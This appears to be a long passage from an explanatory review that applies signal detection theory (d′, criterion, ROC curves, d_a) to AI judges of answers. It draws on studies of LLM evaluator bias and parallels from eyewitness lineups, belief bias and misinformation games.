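A judge can also appear to have a strict or lenient criterion because it prefers a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then asked whether it was a mistake. Of 16 models, 12 were reluctant to act under both wordings. The other four had seemed reluctant mainly because they preferred to answer "No". A study of AI judges can check for this preference by asking both whether an answer is right and whether it is wrong.

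When a model's verdicts hardly vary, its scores can still be used to measure its sensitivity. In *Represented but misread*, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. One model, OLMo 2, called 89% of short chat messages AI-written when the options came in one order and none when they came in the other. The score, which is the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of the answer "human", still ranked the texts from most to least AI-like, so it gave a measure of sensitivity that did not depend on the threshold.

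### Does the theory fit language models?

*Represented but misread* changed the stated share of AI texts and reversed the answer options. If the theory fits, these two manipulations should move only the criterion, and their effect was almost entirely on the criterion.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts, 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
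| Order of the answer options | 0.78 | 0.16 |

The stated share shifted the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not shift. The changes in d′ were small and went in both directions, but not all of them were due to chance. Their 95% confidence intervals excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four.

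The clearest evidence comes from the 14 comparisons in which the answers varied enough under every prompt. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, while d′ shifted reliably in three, by 0.10 on average. The theory is therefore a good approximation for these models, but a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ between two prompts is weak evidence that a format changed how well the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

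The models did not use the stated share as probability theory prescribes. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should increase the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text. In models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, the log-odds rose by 6% to 51% of that amount. After further training as assistants, they rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount in five of the six models. Telling an AI judge how many answers are wrong will probably shift its criterion, but researchers have to measure by how much.

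Changing a model's temperature can change its measured sensitivity as well as its criterion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer factual questions in 168,000 trials and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. Raising the temperature moved the criterion, but it also increased measured sensitivity in all six combinations of model and question set. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and the accuracy of Llama-3-Base on one set of questions fell from 59% to 34%. A higher temperature changes which answer the model gives, so the items being judged change along with the criterion. This problem is specific to models that assess their own answers, and doesn't arise when the answers are fixed in advance.

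Cacioli also found signs in all 42 conditions that the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones. If the same is true of AI judges, the usual formula for d′, which assumes equal spread, is only approximate for them.

### Claims of checking that make judges reject

Chen and colleagues tested whether an AI judge is more likely to accept wrong answers when they come with an account of careful checking. Each of the 19 tasks was a request for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The judge saw the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When the recommendation broke a requirement, the judge was always shown the evidence of the error.

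The researchers varied the trace shown with the recommendation. There was either no trace, a concise four-step summary, or a detailed account with a claim that each requirement had been checked. A fourth version added a claim that one particular requirement had been re-examined. For flawed recommendations, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet, so the claim was false. In half the conditions, each review excerpt was also labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable verdicts.

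The table pools the five models' verdicts without labels, with the sign of c reversed from the paper.

| Trace | Pooled accuracy | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.4% | 39% | 2.42 | 0.94 |
| Concise | 75% | 1% | 50% | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 0% | 60% | 2.66 | 1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra claim | 70% | 0% | 60% | 2.68 | 1.58 |

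The judges caught nearly every error throughout, and their accuracy fell only because they rejected more of the correct recommendations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the judges' criterion toward rejection while sensitivity stayed flat.

The judges clearly shifted toward rejection, but the data can't show that their sensitivity stayed the same. With a detailed trace, they rejected all of the roughly 285 flawed recommendations, so the value of d′ depends on the log-linear correction for rates of 0 and 100%. The correction gives a d′ of about 2.7, but would have given about 2.9 with twice as many recommendations and the same rates.

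The true d′ could also be lower than its value of 2.4 with no trace. A judge with a long-run false acceptance rate of 1% could plausibly make no false acceptances in 285 independent verdicts, and at that rate d′ would be about 2.1. The uncertainty is larger still because the 285 verdicts are repeated judgments of 19 tasks.

The problem is clearer in the results for single models. Qwen3-Next-80B caught every flawed recommendation both without a trace and with the longest one, but its false rejections rose from 58% to 96%. By the paper's formula, its d′ fell from 2.19 to 0.67, while Gemma 3 27B's rose from 1.88 to 2.19. Neither change means much. Once a judge catches every error, its measured catch rate can't rise, so each additional false rejection lowers the calculated d′ even if only the threshold has moved.

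The judges' stated reasons are better evidence that they could still find errors. In 98% of their rejections of flawed recommendations, they named the requirement that was actually broken, and this figure hardly changed with the trace. If judging consists of looking for definite flaws, the judges kept finding them and became more cautious about recommendations in which they found none. This is close to Chen and colleagues' interpretation, although it rests on a different model from the two bell curves behind d′.

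Labels reduced false rejections a great deal, but did not stop them from rising as the traces grew.

| Judge | False rejections without labels, no trace → longest trace | False rejections with labels, no trace → longest trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear change |

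Without labels, about 60% of the false rejections included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. This objection was fair, so some of the apparent bias was a reasonable response to poor evidence. With labels, the objection disappeared. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the judge treated a requirement as unmet when no review confirmed it.

The traces barely affected the two Claude models, but these share a developer and differ from the other three in many ways, so the study can't establish what made them steadier. A judge's confidence would not always reveal the problem. Gemma's average confidence was 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it rightly accepted one, but Qwen's averages were 94 and 95.

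Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the claims of checking rather than to length, partly because false rejections levelled off between the two longest traces. But an effect of length could also level off, so a long trace without those claims would be a better test.

They also calculate how the shift would change the number of errors in 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. Judges who see no trace would accept 7 flawed recommendations and reject 195 correct ones, for a total of 202 errors. Judges who see a detailed trace would accept no flawed recommendations and reject 300 correct ones, for a total of 300 errors. The detailed trace would therefore prevent 7 wrong acceptances but add 105 wrong rejections, so it is worth having only if accepting a flawed recommendation is more than 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

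That ratio depends on the even split. If only 10% of recommendations were flawed, the ratio would rise to 135 at the same error rates. The ratio is also very imprecise, because the 1.4% false acceptance rate comes from only four verdicts.

### Explanations that make judges accept

Other explanations push AI judges the opposite way. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. They varied only the explanation that accompanied each answer.

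With no explanation, the judges accepted 77% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones on average. Adding a plain justification raised these rates to 87% and 70%. The criterion fell by an average of 0.39, with no clear change in d′. Pooled accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges accepted almost enough additional right answers to offset the additional wrong ones. Arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain justifications.

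Explanations increased trust only when they fit the answer. Generic text moved the criterion slightly toward skepticism, by 0.08, and reasoning copied from a different question moved it by 0.95 in the same direction. This suggests one way to reconcile the study with Chen and colleagues' results. The explanations that increased trust gave specific reasons for the answer, while the restaurant traces mostly asserted that someone had checked. Judges may treat specific reasons as evidence but see an assertion that someone checked as another claim they have to verify.

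The instructions could also explain the difference. Chen and colleagues told their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. When Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively, Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate for wrong answers with persuasive explanations rose by 23 percentage points, although InternVL3.5-8B's fell by one point. The two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

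### Judges that accept nearly everything

Some AI judges are strongly biased toward acceptance by default. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student Python programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias".

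Pooled accuracy hides the bias because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would be right 91% of the time, while one that accepts all feedback would be right 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, which made it look like an exception, but it also accepted a smaller share of the valid feedback (83.8%) than any other judge. The first row of the table shows a judge exactly at the limits of 96% and 25%.

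| Judge | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at the limits | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 46.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Panel of 14 with minority veto | 95.5% | 69.1% | 1.20 | −1.10 |

Under the equal-variance model, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better at telling valid from invalid feedback than a judge at the limits; it was only less likely to accept feedback.

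The panel in the last row is the first of two remedies that Jain and colleagues propose. It rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. A simple majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while the four-vote veto caught 30.9%. The 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could catch that portion without rejecting everything.

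The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The panel's estimates were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, partly because of which models were tested. At the panel's average error rates, false acceptances and false rejections cancel out when about 94% of the feedback is valid, and the valid share for the six models with human labels ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%. If only 60% of a model's feedback were valid, a panel with the same error rates would estimate about 85%.

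The second remedy estimates the judges' error rates and corrects for them, much like the Rogan–Gladen correction. Jain and colleagues had every judge assess every model's feedback, then looked for the error rates and shares of valid feedback that best explained all 196 scores. The largest error was 15.8 points with no human labels, but with labels for five models, the largest error on the remaining one fell to 1.2 points. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, the method assumes stable error rates. It also corrects only the overall score, so it does not protect individual students from invalid feedback.

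### Example verdicts in the prompt

Developers often show an AI judge a few example answers with the correct verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of verdicts in those examples affects the judge. They gave four examples to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which then judged whether an AI's answer to a question about a video matched a reference answer. They compared its verdicts with human verdicts on a fixed set of 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. People accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers.

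The published counts of false acceptances and false rejections are enough to calculate d′ and c, taking the human verdicts as correct.

| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA: accepted | d′ | c | MSVD-QA: accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 0.93 | −0.16 | 64.0% | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 0.43 | −0.11 | 61.5% | 0.56 | −0.23 |
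| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 0.78 | −0.08 | 66.0% | 0.95 | −0.32 |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 0.84 | −1.12 | 83.0% | 0.71 | −0.91 |

Examples skewed toward acceptance raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rate. An equal skew toward rejection had almost no effect. The criterion fell sharply with the acceptance-skewed examples, while d′ stayed within the range of the other example sets. Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so a moderate change in sensitivity could have gone undetected.

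Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward accepting answers, so examples of acceptance strengthened that tendency, while examples of rejection had to overcome it first. The evidence for this is weak. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did, and the researchers did not record the scores that would show how close the judge came to accepting the answers it rejected.

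The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from only one set of examples skewed in each direction and one small judge. The acceptance-skewed set had a different mix of question types from the others, although that seems unlikely to explain such a large jump. A stronger skew toward rejection might also have an effect. Even so, the skew toward acceptance did have an effect, and developers are more likely to introduce that one by accident because they tend to pick good answers as examples. Using equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples would avoid the problem with no extra effort.

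## ROC curves and why measures of sensitivity can disagree

Nearly every d′ in the preceding sections was calculated from one pair of acceptance rates, on the assumption that right and wrong answers vary equally in how correct they look. To check this assumption, researchers need to know how often the judge would accept right and wrong answers at other thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these rates.

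An ROC curve plots the acceptance rate for right answers on the vertical axis against the false acceptance rate, the rate of accepting wrong answers, on the horizontal axis. A judge who rejects everything is in the bottom left corner, and one who accepts everything is in the top right. Judges who guess fall on the diagonal between these corners. When a judge with some ability relaxes the threshold for accepting answers, the acceptance rate for right answers at first rises faster than the false acceptance rate, so the curve bows above the diagonal. A judge who becomes more trusting or skeptical moves along the same curve unless their ability also changes, which puts them on a different curve.

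### Drawing the curve from confidence ratings

Researchers could trace the ROC curve by asking a judge to be strict in one session and lenient in the next. Confidence ratings are more efficient because they give several points on the curve from one session. Suppose a judge rates 100 right and 100 wrong answers on a four-level confidence scale.

| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers at this level or higher | Wrong answers at this level or higher |
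|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely right | 55 | 16 | 55% | 16% |
| Probably right | 24 | 34 | 79% | 50% |
| Probably wrong | 14 | 34 | 93% | 84% |
| Surely wrong | 7 | 16 | 100% | 100% |

Each confidence level can serve as a threshold for accepting an answer. If only "surely right" counts as accepting, the judge accepts 55% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. If "probably right" also counts, the rates are 79% and 50%. The bottom row counts every level as accepting, so both rates are 100% for every judge, and four levels give only three useful points.

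Radiologists have long used ROC curves to compare ways of presenting evidence. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, 2012) describes a study in which radiologists rated the chance of cancer from film or digital mammograms on a seven-point scale. The curves for film and digital were almost identical overall, but the digital curve was higher in three subgroups of women.

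The area under the curve, or AUC, is the share of the square that lies below the curve. It is 0.5 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Joining the points from the table with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.72.

A judge can have an ability that shows in its confidence ratings but not in its verdicts. In a pilot for *Represented but misread*, four commercial models judged whether people or AIs had written German chat messages, and none called more than 16% of the AI messages AI-written. Yet the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 gave AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Those of GPT-5.4-mini gave AUCs of 0.20 to 0.34, so it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. Moving the threshold would therefore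 help Claude Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.4-mini.

### The curve that each measure assumes

Any measure that combines the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers into one number gives some pairs of rates the same score. A line on the graph through pairs with the same score is the ROC curve implied by the measure.

| Measure | Assumed curve |
|---|---|
| Difference between the acceptance rates (Youden's J) | Straight line parallel to the diagonal |
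| Pooled accuracy, with a share *w* of wrong answers | Straight line with slope *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) |
| Ratio of the acceptance rates | Straight line through the bottom left corner |
| d′ | Bowed curve, symmetric about the other diagonal |

Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, and precision on a fixed mix of answers ranks them in the same order as the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate. Another measure, A′, also depends on assumptions despite its reputation for needing none, and Mickes and colleagues call those assumptions "wildly implausible".

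The right measure depends on how the judge works. The judge described earlier finds a definite flaw in half of the wrong answers and never in a right one. Extra caution lowers this judge's d′ even though the judge's ability has not changed. The ratio that Bo and colleagues used for AI advice stays at 2, so it is the right measure for this judge, although it is misleading for judges with bell-shaped impressions.

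Even with bell curves, d′ fails if one curve is wider than the other. The ratings in the table above fit a judge for whom wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and right answers have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Right answers might vary more if some are obviously correct and others are correct but badly explained. The next table shows the effect of moving only the threshold.

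| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% | 84% | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 79% | 50% | 0.29 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 55% | 16% | 0.39 | 3.5 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 30% | 2% | 0.27 | 13 | 1.47 |

Suppose a new format only makes the judge more skeptical, moving the threshold from 0 to 1. The difference rises from 0.29 to 0.39 and d′ from 0.80 to 1.13, so a researcher using either measure would conclude that the format had made answers easier to check. If the threshold then moves from 1 to 2, d′ rises again but the difference falls, so one measure shows an improvement and the other a decline, although the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones has not changed.

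Here the error in d′ depends on the judge's threshold, *t*. Because d′ is 0.8 + *t*/3, each one-unit step toward skepticism adds a third of a point. If wrong answers varied more than right ones, skepticism would lower d′ instead. The earlier pattern test would not give a misleading result in this case, because this is the mixed pattern.

### Unequal spread and d_a

The unequal-variance model keeps the two bell curves but lets their widths differ. It predicts that if researchers convert both acceptance rates to z values, the ROC curve becomes a straight line whose slope is

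*s* = standard deviation for wrong answers ÷ standard deviation for right answers.

For this judge, *s* is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. The ratings alone are enough to estimate it. The strictest point in the ratings table has z values of 0.13 for right answers and −0.99 for wrong ones, and the most lenient has 1.48 and 0.99. The line between these points has a slope of 0.68.

With the slope, researchers can calculate d_a, which measures the distance between the centres of the curves in units of an average of their two standard deviations (the root mean square):

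d_a = √[2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)] × [z(acceptance rate for right answers) − *s* × z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)].

For the judge above, d_a is 0.94 at every threshold. When the spreads are equal, *s* is 1 and d_a equals d′.

The area under the smooth curve doesn't depend on the threshold either. For this judge the area is 0.75, which is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d_a ÷ √2. The area calculated from the ratings was only 0.72 because straight lines between the points cut off part of the area under a bowed curve.

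How much area the straight lines cut off depends on where the points lie. If a very trusting version of the same judge divides the four rating levels at −2, −1 and 0, the straight-line AUC is 0.64. If a skeptical version divides them at 0, 1 and 2, it is 0.74. The straight-line AUC can therefore also make skepticism look like a gain in ability, particularly when the scale has few levels. Fitting a smooth curve avoids the problem if the model is right.

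Two formats with the same AUC can also suit different purposes. Suppose both have an AUC of 0.75, but in format A right answers vary 1.5 times as much as wrong ones, while in format B they vary equally. A strict judge who accepts 5% of wrong answers would accept 38% of right ones with format A and only 24% with format B. A lenient judge who accepts half of the wrong answers would accept 79% of right ones with format A and 83% with format B.

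Researchers who have only one pair of acceptance rates per format cannot estimate *s*, but they can check how much their conclusion depends on it. The invented judge from the earlier sections accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in the original format, and 80% and 15% in the new one.

| Spread of right answers compared with wrong ones | d_a, original format | d_a, new format |
|---|---|---|
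| 1.5 times as wide | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| Equal | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| Two-thirds as wide | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The new format looks slightly worse, about the same or clearly better depending on which of three assumptions we make, and two pairs of rates are not enough to test them. In the highlighting experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, highlights lower d_a by 0.11, 0.25 or 0.38 under the same assumptions, so the direction of the effect doesn't change. Cacioli's evidence that right answers vary more came from models assessing their own answers. If it also holds for models judging other answers, the top row is the main concern for AI judges.

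### Errors that larger samples make worse

*Stop using d′ and start using da* (Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein) shows that more data makes false findings more likely when a measure assumes the wrong curve, although researchers normally expect more data to protect against them. The paper repeats and extends simulations that Rotello and colleagues published in 2008, based on memory tests in which people say whether they have seen an item before. Each simulated person had the same ability in two conditions but a stricter threshold in one of them. A statistical test at the usual significance level should report a difference in ability about 5% of the time.

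Levi and colleagues ran 1,476 versions of this experiment 10,000 times each. The false finding rate for d′ stayed near 5% only when the two bell curves had equal spread. For the difference between acceptance rates, it stayed near 5% only when the impressions followed flat distributions. In all other cases, the rate was higher and rose with the number of people and trials. In memory experiments, the spread is typically about 25% larger for familiar items than for new ones. With that difference in spread, 100 people and 256 trials, tests on d′ gave a false finding practically every time.

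A larger sample has this effect because it reduces random error but not the built-in error. In the example above, d′ is 0.33 higher at the stricter threshold however many answers the judge sees. This false difference might not show up in a small study, but it will show up in a large one and in every careful replication. The risk is especially high with AI judges because researchers can collect thousands of verdicts from them at little cost.

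In the same simulations, d_a produced false findings about 5% of the time for bell curves of equal or unequal width. It did worse with flat distributions. It also did worse when many people gave few ratings each, because those ratings gave a poor estimate of each person's *s*. With 100 people and 64 trials per condition, the rate was about 10%. The method needs at least three usable points per person in each condition. Students in the highlighting experiment judged ten answers each, which is far too little data for this method.

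The simulations show only what follows if the model is right. Levi and colleagues say that d_a must still be tested on real data, where, for example, one confidence rating can influence the next.

### Police lineups

The best-known real case involves police lineups. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees the suspect and several innocent stand-ins, called fillers, all at once. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees them one at a time and decides about each. Psychologists long compared the two procedures by the "diagnosticity ratio", the rate of identifying guilty suspects divided by the rate of identifying innocent suspects.

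Mickes and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Steblay, Dysart and Wells. On average, witnesses identified 52% of guilty suspects and 28% of innocent ones in simultaneous lineups, compared with 44% and 15% in sequential ones. The ratio of guilty to innocent identification rates was 1.86 for simultaneous lineups and 2.93 for sequential ones, and many psychologists concluded that the sequential procedure was better. By 2013, about 30% of American police agencies had adopted it.

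But sequential lineups reduced both correct and false identifications, which is the mixed pattern. The ratio of correct to false identifications rises whenever witnesses become more cautious, so it could not show which procedure helped witnesses discriminate better. The average rates also give sequential lineups a higher d′, 0.89 against 0.63, but only if the equal-variance model holds for lineups. Mickes and colleagues point out that the two pairs of rates could lie on the same ROC curve, or on two different curves, with either procedure having the higher one.

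The researchers showed people a video of a man stealing a laptop from an office, then one of two types of lineup. Half of the lineups included the thief. Anyone who picked a face rated their confidence from 10 to 100, and the researchers drew the curves from these ratings. Because some mistaken choices fall on fillers, an innocent suspect in a fair six-person lineup gets picked at most about a sixth of the time. The researchers therefore compared partial AUCs, which cover only the range of false identification rates that occurred.

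In the first experiment, with 598 students, the partial AUC was 0.13 for simultaneous lineups and 0.09 for sequential ones, a significant difference. In the second, with 631 people online, the values were 0.22 and 0.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third, with 556 people, the lineups without the thief contained a lookalike made by altering the thief's photograph, and the ROC curves for the two lineup types were very similar. None of the experiments showed an advantage for sequential lineups.

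The second experiment also shows how the ratio could have misled researchers for so long. Suppose witnesses pick someone from a simultaneous lineup if they are at least 10% confident, but from a sequential lineup only if they are at least 60% confident. The first two rows of the table give the resulting rates and the d′ calculated from them.

| Lineup | Minimum confidence | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Ratio | d′ |
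|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 10% | 53.0% | 9.8% | 5.4 | 1.37 |
| Sequential | 60% | 35.9% | 5.6% | 6.4 | 1.23 |
| Simultaneous | 70% | 43.2% | 5.7% | 7.6 | 1.41 |

Police who want a false identification rate near 5.6% would miss fewer guilty suspects by keeping the simultaneous lineup and counting only identifications made with at least 70% confidence than by switching to sequential lineups, even though sequential lineups have the better ratio.

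In this table, d′ is higher for simultaneous lineups at both thresholds and barely changes from one threshold to the other. Mickes et al. (2014) also found, in other lineup data, that d′ far outperforms the ratio when researchers have only one pair of rates. Even if the curve d′ assumes is slightly wrong, d′ can still be much better than the ratio, which assumes a straight line.

A witness viewing a lineup can choose the suspect, a filler or nobody. According to *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, Wells, Smalarz and Smith object that the usual ROC analysis combines the last two responses. A procedure could then reach a higher curve because its fillers draw mistaken choices away from innocent suspects, without helping witnesses recognise the guilty. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* adds that partial AUCs waste the information in filler choices.

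*ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* simulated witnesses whose memories were equally strong in both lineup procedures, but the procedures produced different ROC curves. In the sequential lineup only the first identification counted, so a very lenient witness often picked a filler before reaching the guilty suspect. A witness who said yes to every face would identify the guilty suspect only one time in six. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* argues that researchers therefore need a separate model of each procedure to measure memory.

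These objections limit what a curve can explain, but they matter less to police choosing a lineup procedure. Police need to know how well a procedure separates guilty suspects from innocent ones, whatever the reason. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* reports that laboratory studies don't always find a difference, but that every significant difference has favoured simultaneous lineups.

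Checking an AI's answer is simpler when the judge can only accept or reject it, because there is no third response. The objections apply again when a judge must also name the faulty step, as in the study of interactive explanations by Zhou and colleagues, or choose the best of several answers. A judge who rejects a solution but blames the wrong step is like a witness who picks a filler from a lineup.

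### Believable conclusions

People who check an argument tend to accept it more readily if they already believe its conclusion. Suppose no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though that conclusion is true anyway. People accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions like this one about 70% of the time, but accept those with unbelievable conclusions only about 10% of the time.

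Researchers also found a larger gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions were unbelievable. For about three decades, they took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe, and built theories to explain why.

A change of criterion can produce the same result. Suppose people reason equally well about believable and unbelievable conclusions, with a d′ of 1 for both. If they accept 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, they will accept 94% of the valid ones, a gap of 24 points. If they are stricter about unbelievable conclusions and accept only 10% of the invalid arguments, they will accept 39% of the valid ones, and the gap grows to 29 points.

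Dube, Rotello and Heit tested this in 2010 by collecting confidence ratings in three experiments. The ROC curves were bowed, so the difference between acceptance rates was the wrong measure. They inferred that believable conclusions make people more willing to accept an argument, as *The neural correlates of belief bias* recounts. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues say in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2018) that this result called every existing theory of belief bias into question.

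Critics replied that the curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most earlier studies. A rating scale can itself bend the curve. A person who either sees that an argument is invalid or has no idea might still spread their ratings over several levels, for instance to avoid the extremes. Researchers can test for this by asking only for "valid" or "invalid" and shifting the criterion in another way, such as changing the share of valid arguments. Dube and colleagues did this in one experiment and again found a bowed curve.

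Later work supports a change of criterion but doesn't rule out a change in reasoning. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a 2013 study by Trippas and colleagues found that belief consistently shifted the criterion but affected accuracy only under certain conditions, such as when people of higher cognitive ability had unlimited time for complex arguments. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, use a two-step signal detection model to argue that belief shifts only the criterion.

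### Games that teach people to spot fake news

In the online game Bad News, players learn common misinformation techniques by using them to win followers. More than a million people have played it. In early studies, players rated the reliability of headlines before and after the game, and rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. In *Good News about Bad News* (2020), Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden reported a fall of 0.60 standard deviations in a randomised experiment with 198 people.

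Lower ratings for fake headlines after playing the Bad News game could mean that players have learned to recognise them or that they now distrust all headlines. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the available data with ROC curves, treating each level of the reliability scale as a threshold. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) summarises the results. In the experiment by Basol and colleagues, the game moved players toward skepticism by 0.47 standard deviations but improved discrimination by only 0.09, which was not significant. In all but two of the reanalysed cases, the game made players more skeptical without improving discrimination.

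One exception was the original study of the game, with about 14,000 players. Its true headlines had been so widely reported that players rated them near the top of the scale from the start. The other exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, where discrimination rose by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier to judge.

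Seabrooke and colleagues tested this explanation with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Discrimination did not improve even among those who saw the sets in the original order, so easier headlines don't fully explain the earlier result either. Each test had only two true headlines and six fake ones, which makes one person's AUC very imprecise.

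A 2023 meta-analysis by Lu, Hu and colleagues is more favourable to such training. It found that teaching people about misinformation techniques in advance improves their discernment, but it covered many methods besides games. In the studies that both reviews included, it too found that trust in real news mostly fell.

In a study of 516 Swedish school students, the average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues consider this negligible because the reported effect size is only 0.06 standard deviations. But a rise of 0.04 equals 0.06 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is about 0.67, and scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.87 cannot have one above 0.34. The improvement may therefore be larger than the reported effect size indicates, although the study had no control group and used the same headlines in both tests.

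The game Bad News may work better when players also get feedback. Leder and colleagues had 2,558 people play it, and some then did exercises with feedback on whether their judgments were correct. Without the exercises, players became more skeptical by 0.35 standard deviations, and their discrimination did not improve. With the exercises, skepticism rose by only 0.16 standard deviations, and discrimination rose by 0.06, which was statistically significant but very small.

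## What sets a judge's criterion and when moving it is worthwhile

A judge of fixed ability can reach any point on one ROC curve, but the errors at some points do more harm than at others. The least harmful point depends on how many answers are wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

### The cheapest threshold

Accepting an answer does harm only if the answer is wrong, and rejecting it does harm only if it is right. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost low should therefore accept an answer when

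P(right | impression) × cost of false rejection > P(wrong | impression) × cost of false acceptance.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right equal the odds before the judge read it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio (how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to produce this impression). The judge should therefore accept when

likelihood ratio > [P(wrong) × cost of false acceptance] ÷ [P(right) × cost of false rejection].

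The right-hand side is the best value of β, the likelihood ratio at the threshold. In the equal-variance model ln β = d′ × c, so

best c = ln(best β) ÷ d′.

Suppose a judge has d′ = 1 and 10% of the answers are wrong. If both errors are equally harmful, the best β is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 and the best c is −2.20. Out of 1,000 answers, this judge rejects about 3 of the 900 right ones and 4 or 5 of the 100 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 90.1%. Accepting every answer unread would give 90%. If a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, the extra harm exactly offsets the rarity of wrong answers, and the best c is 0.

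The table gives costs per 1,000 answers, with one false rejection as the unit.

| Cost of a false acceptance | Best c | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost | Cost of accepting all or rejecting all, whichever is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.20 | 99.7% | 95.5% | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | −1.10 | 94.5% | 72.5% | 267 | 300 |
| 9 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 555 | 900 |
| 27 | +1.10 | 27.5% | 5.5% | 801 | 900 |

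Reading the answers barely reduces the cost in the top row but cuts it by more than a third in the third row. A judge doesn't have to hit the best threshold exactly. In the third row, missing it by a quarter of a standard deviation raises the cost only from 555 to 565.

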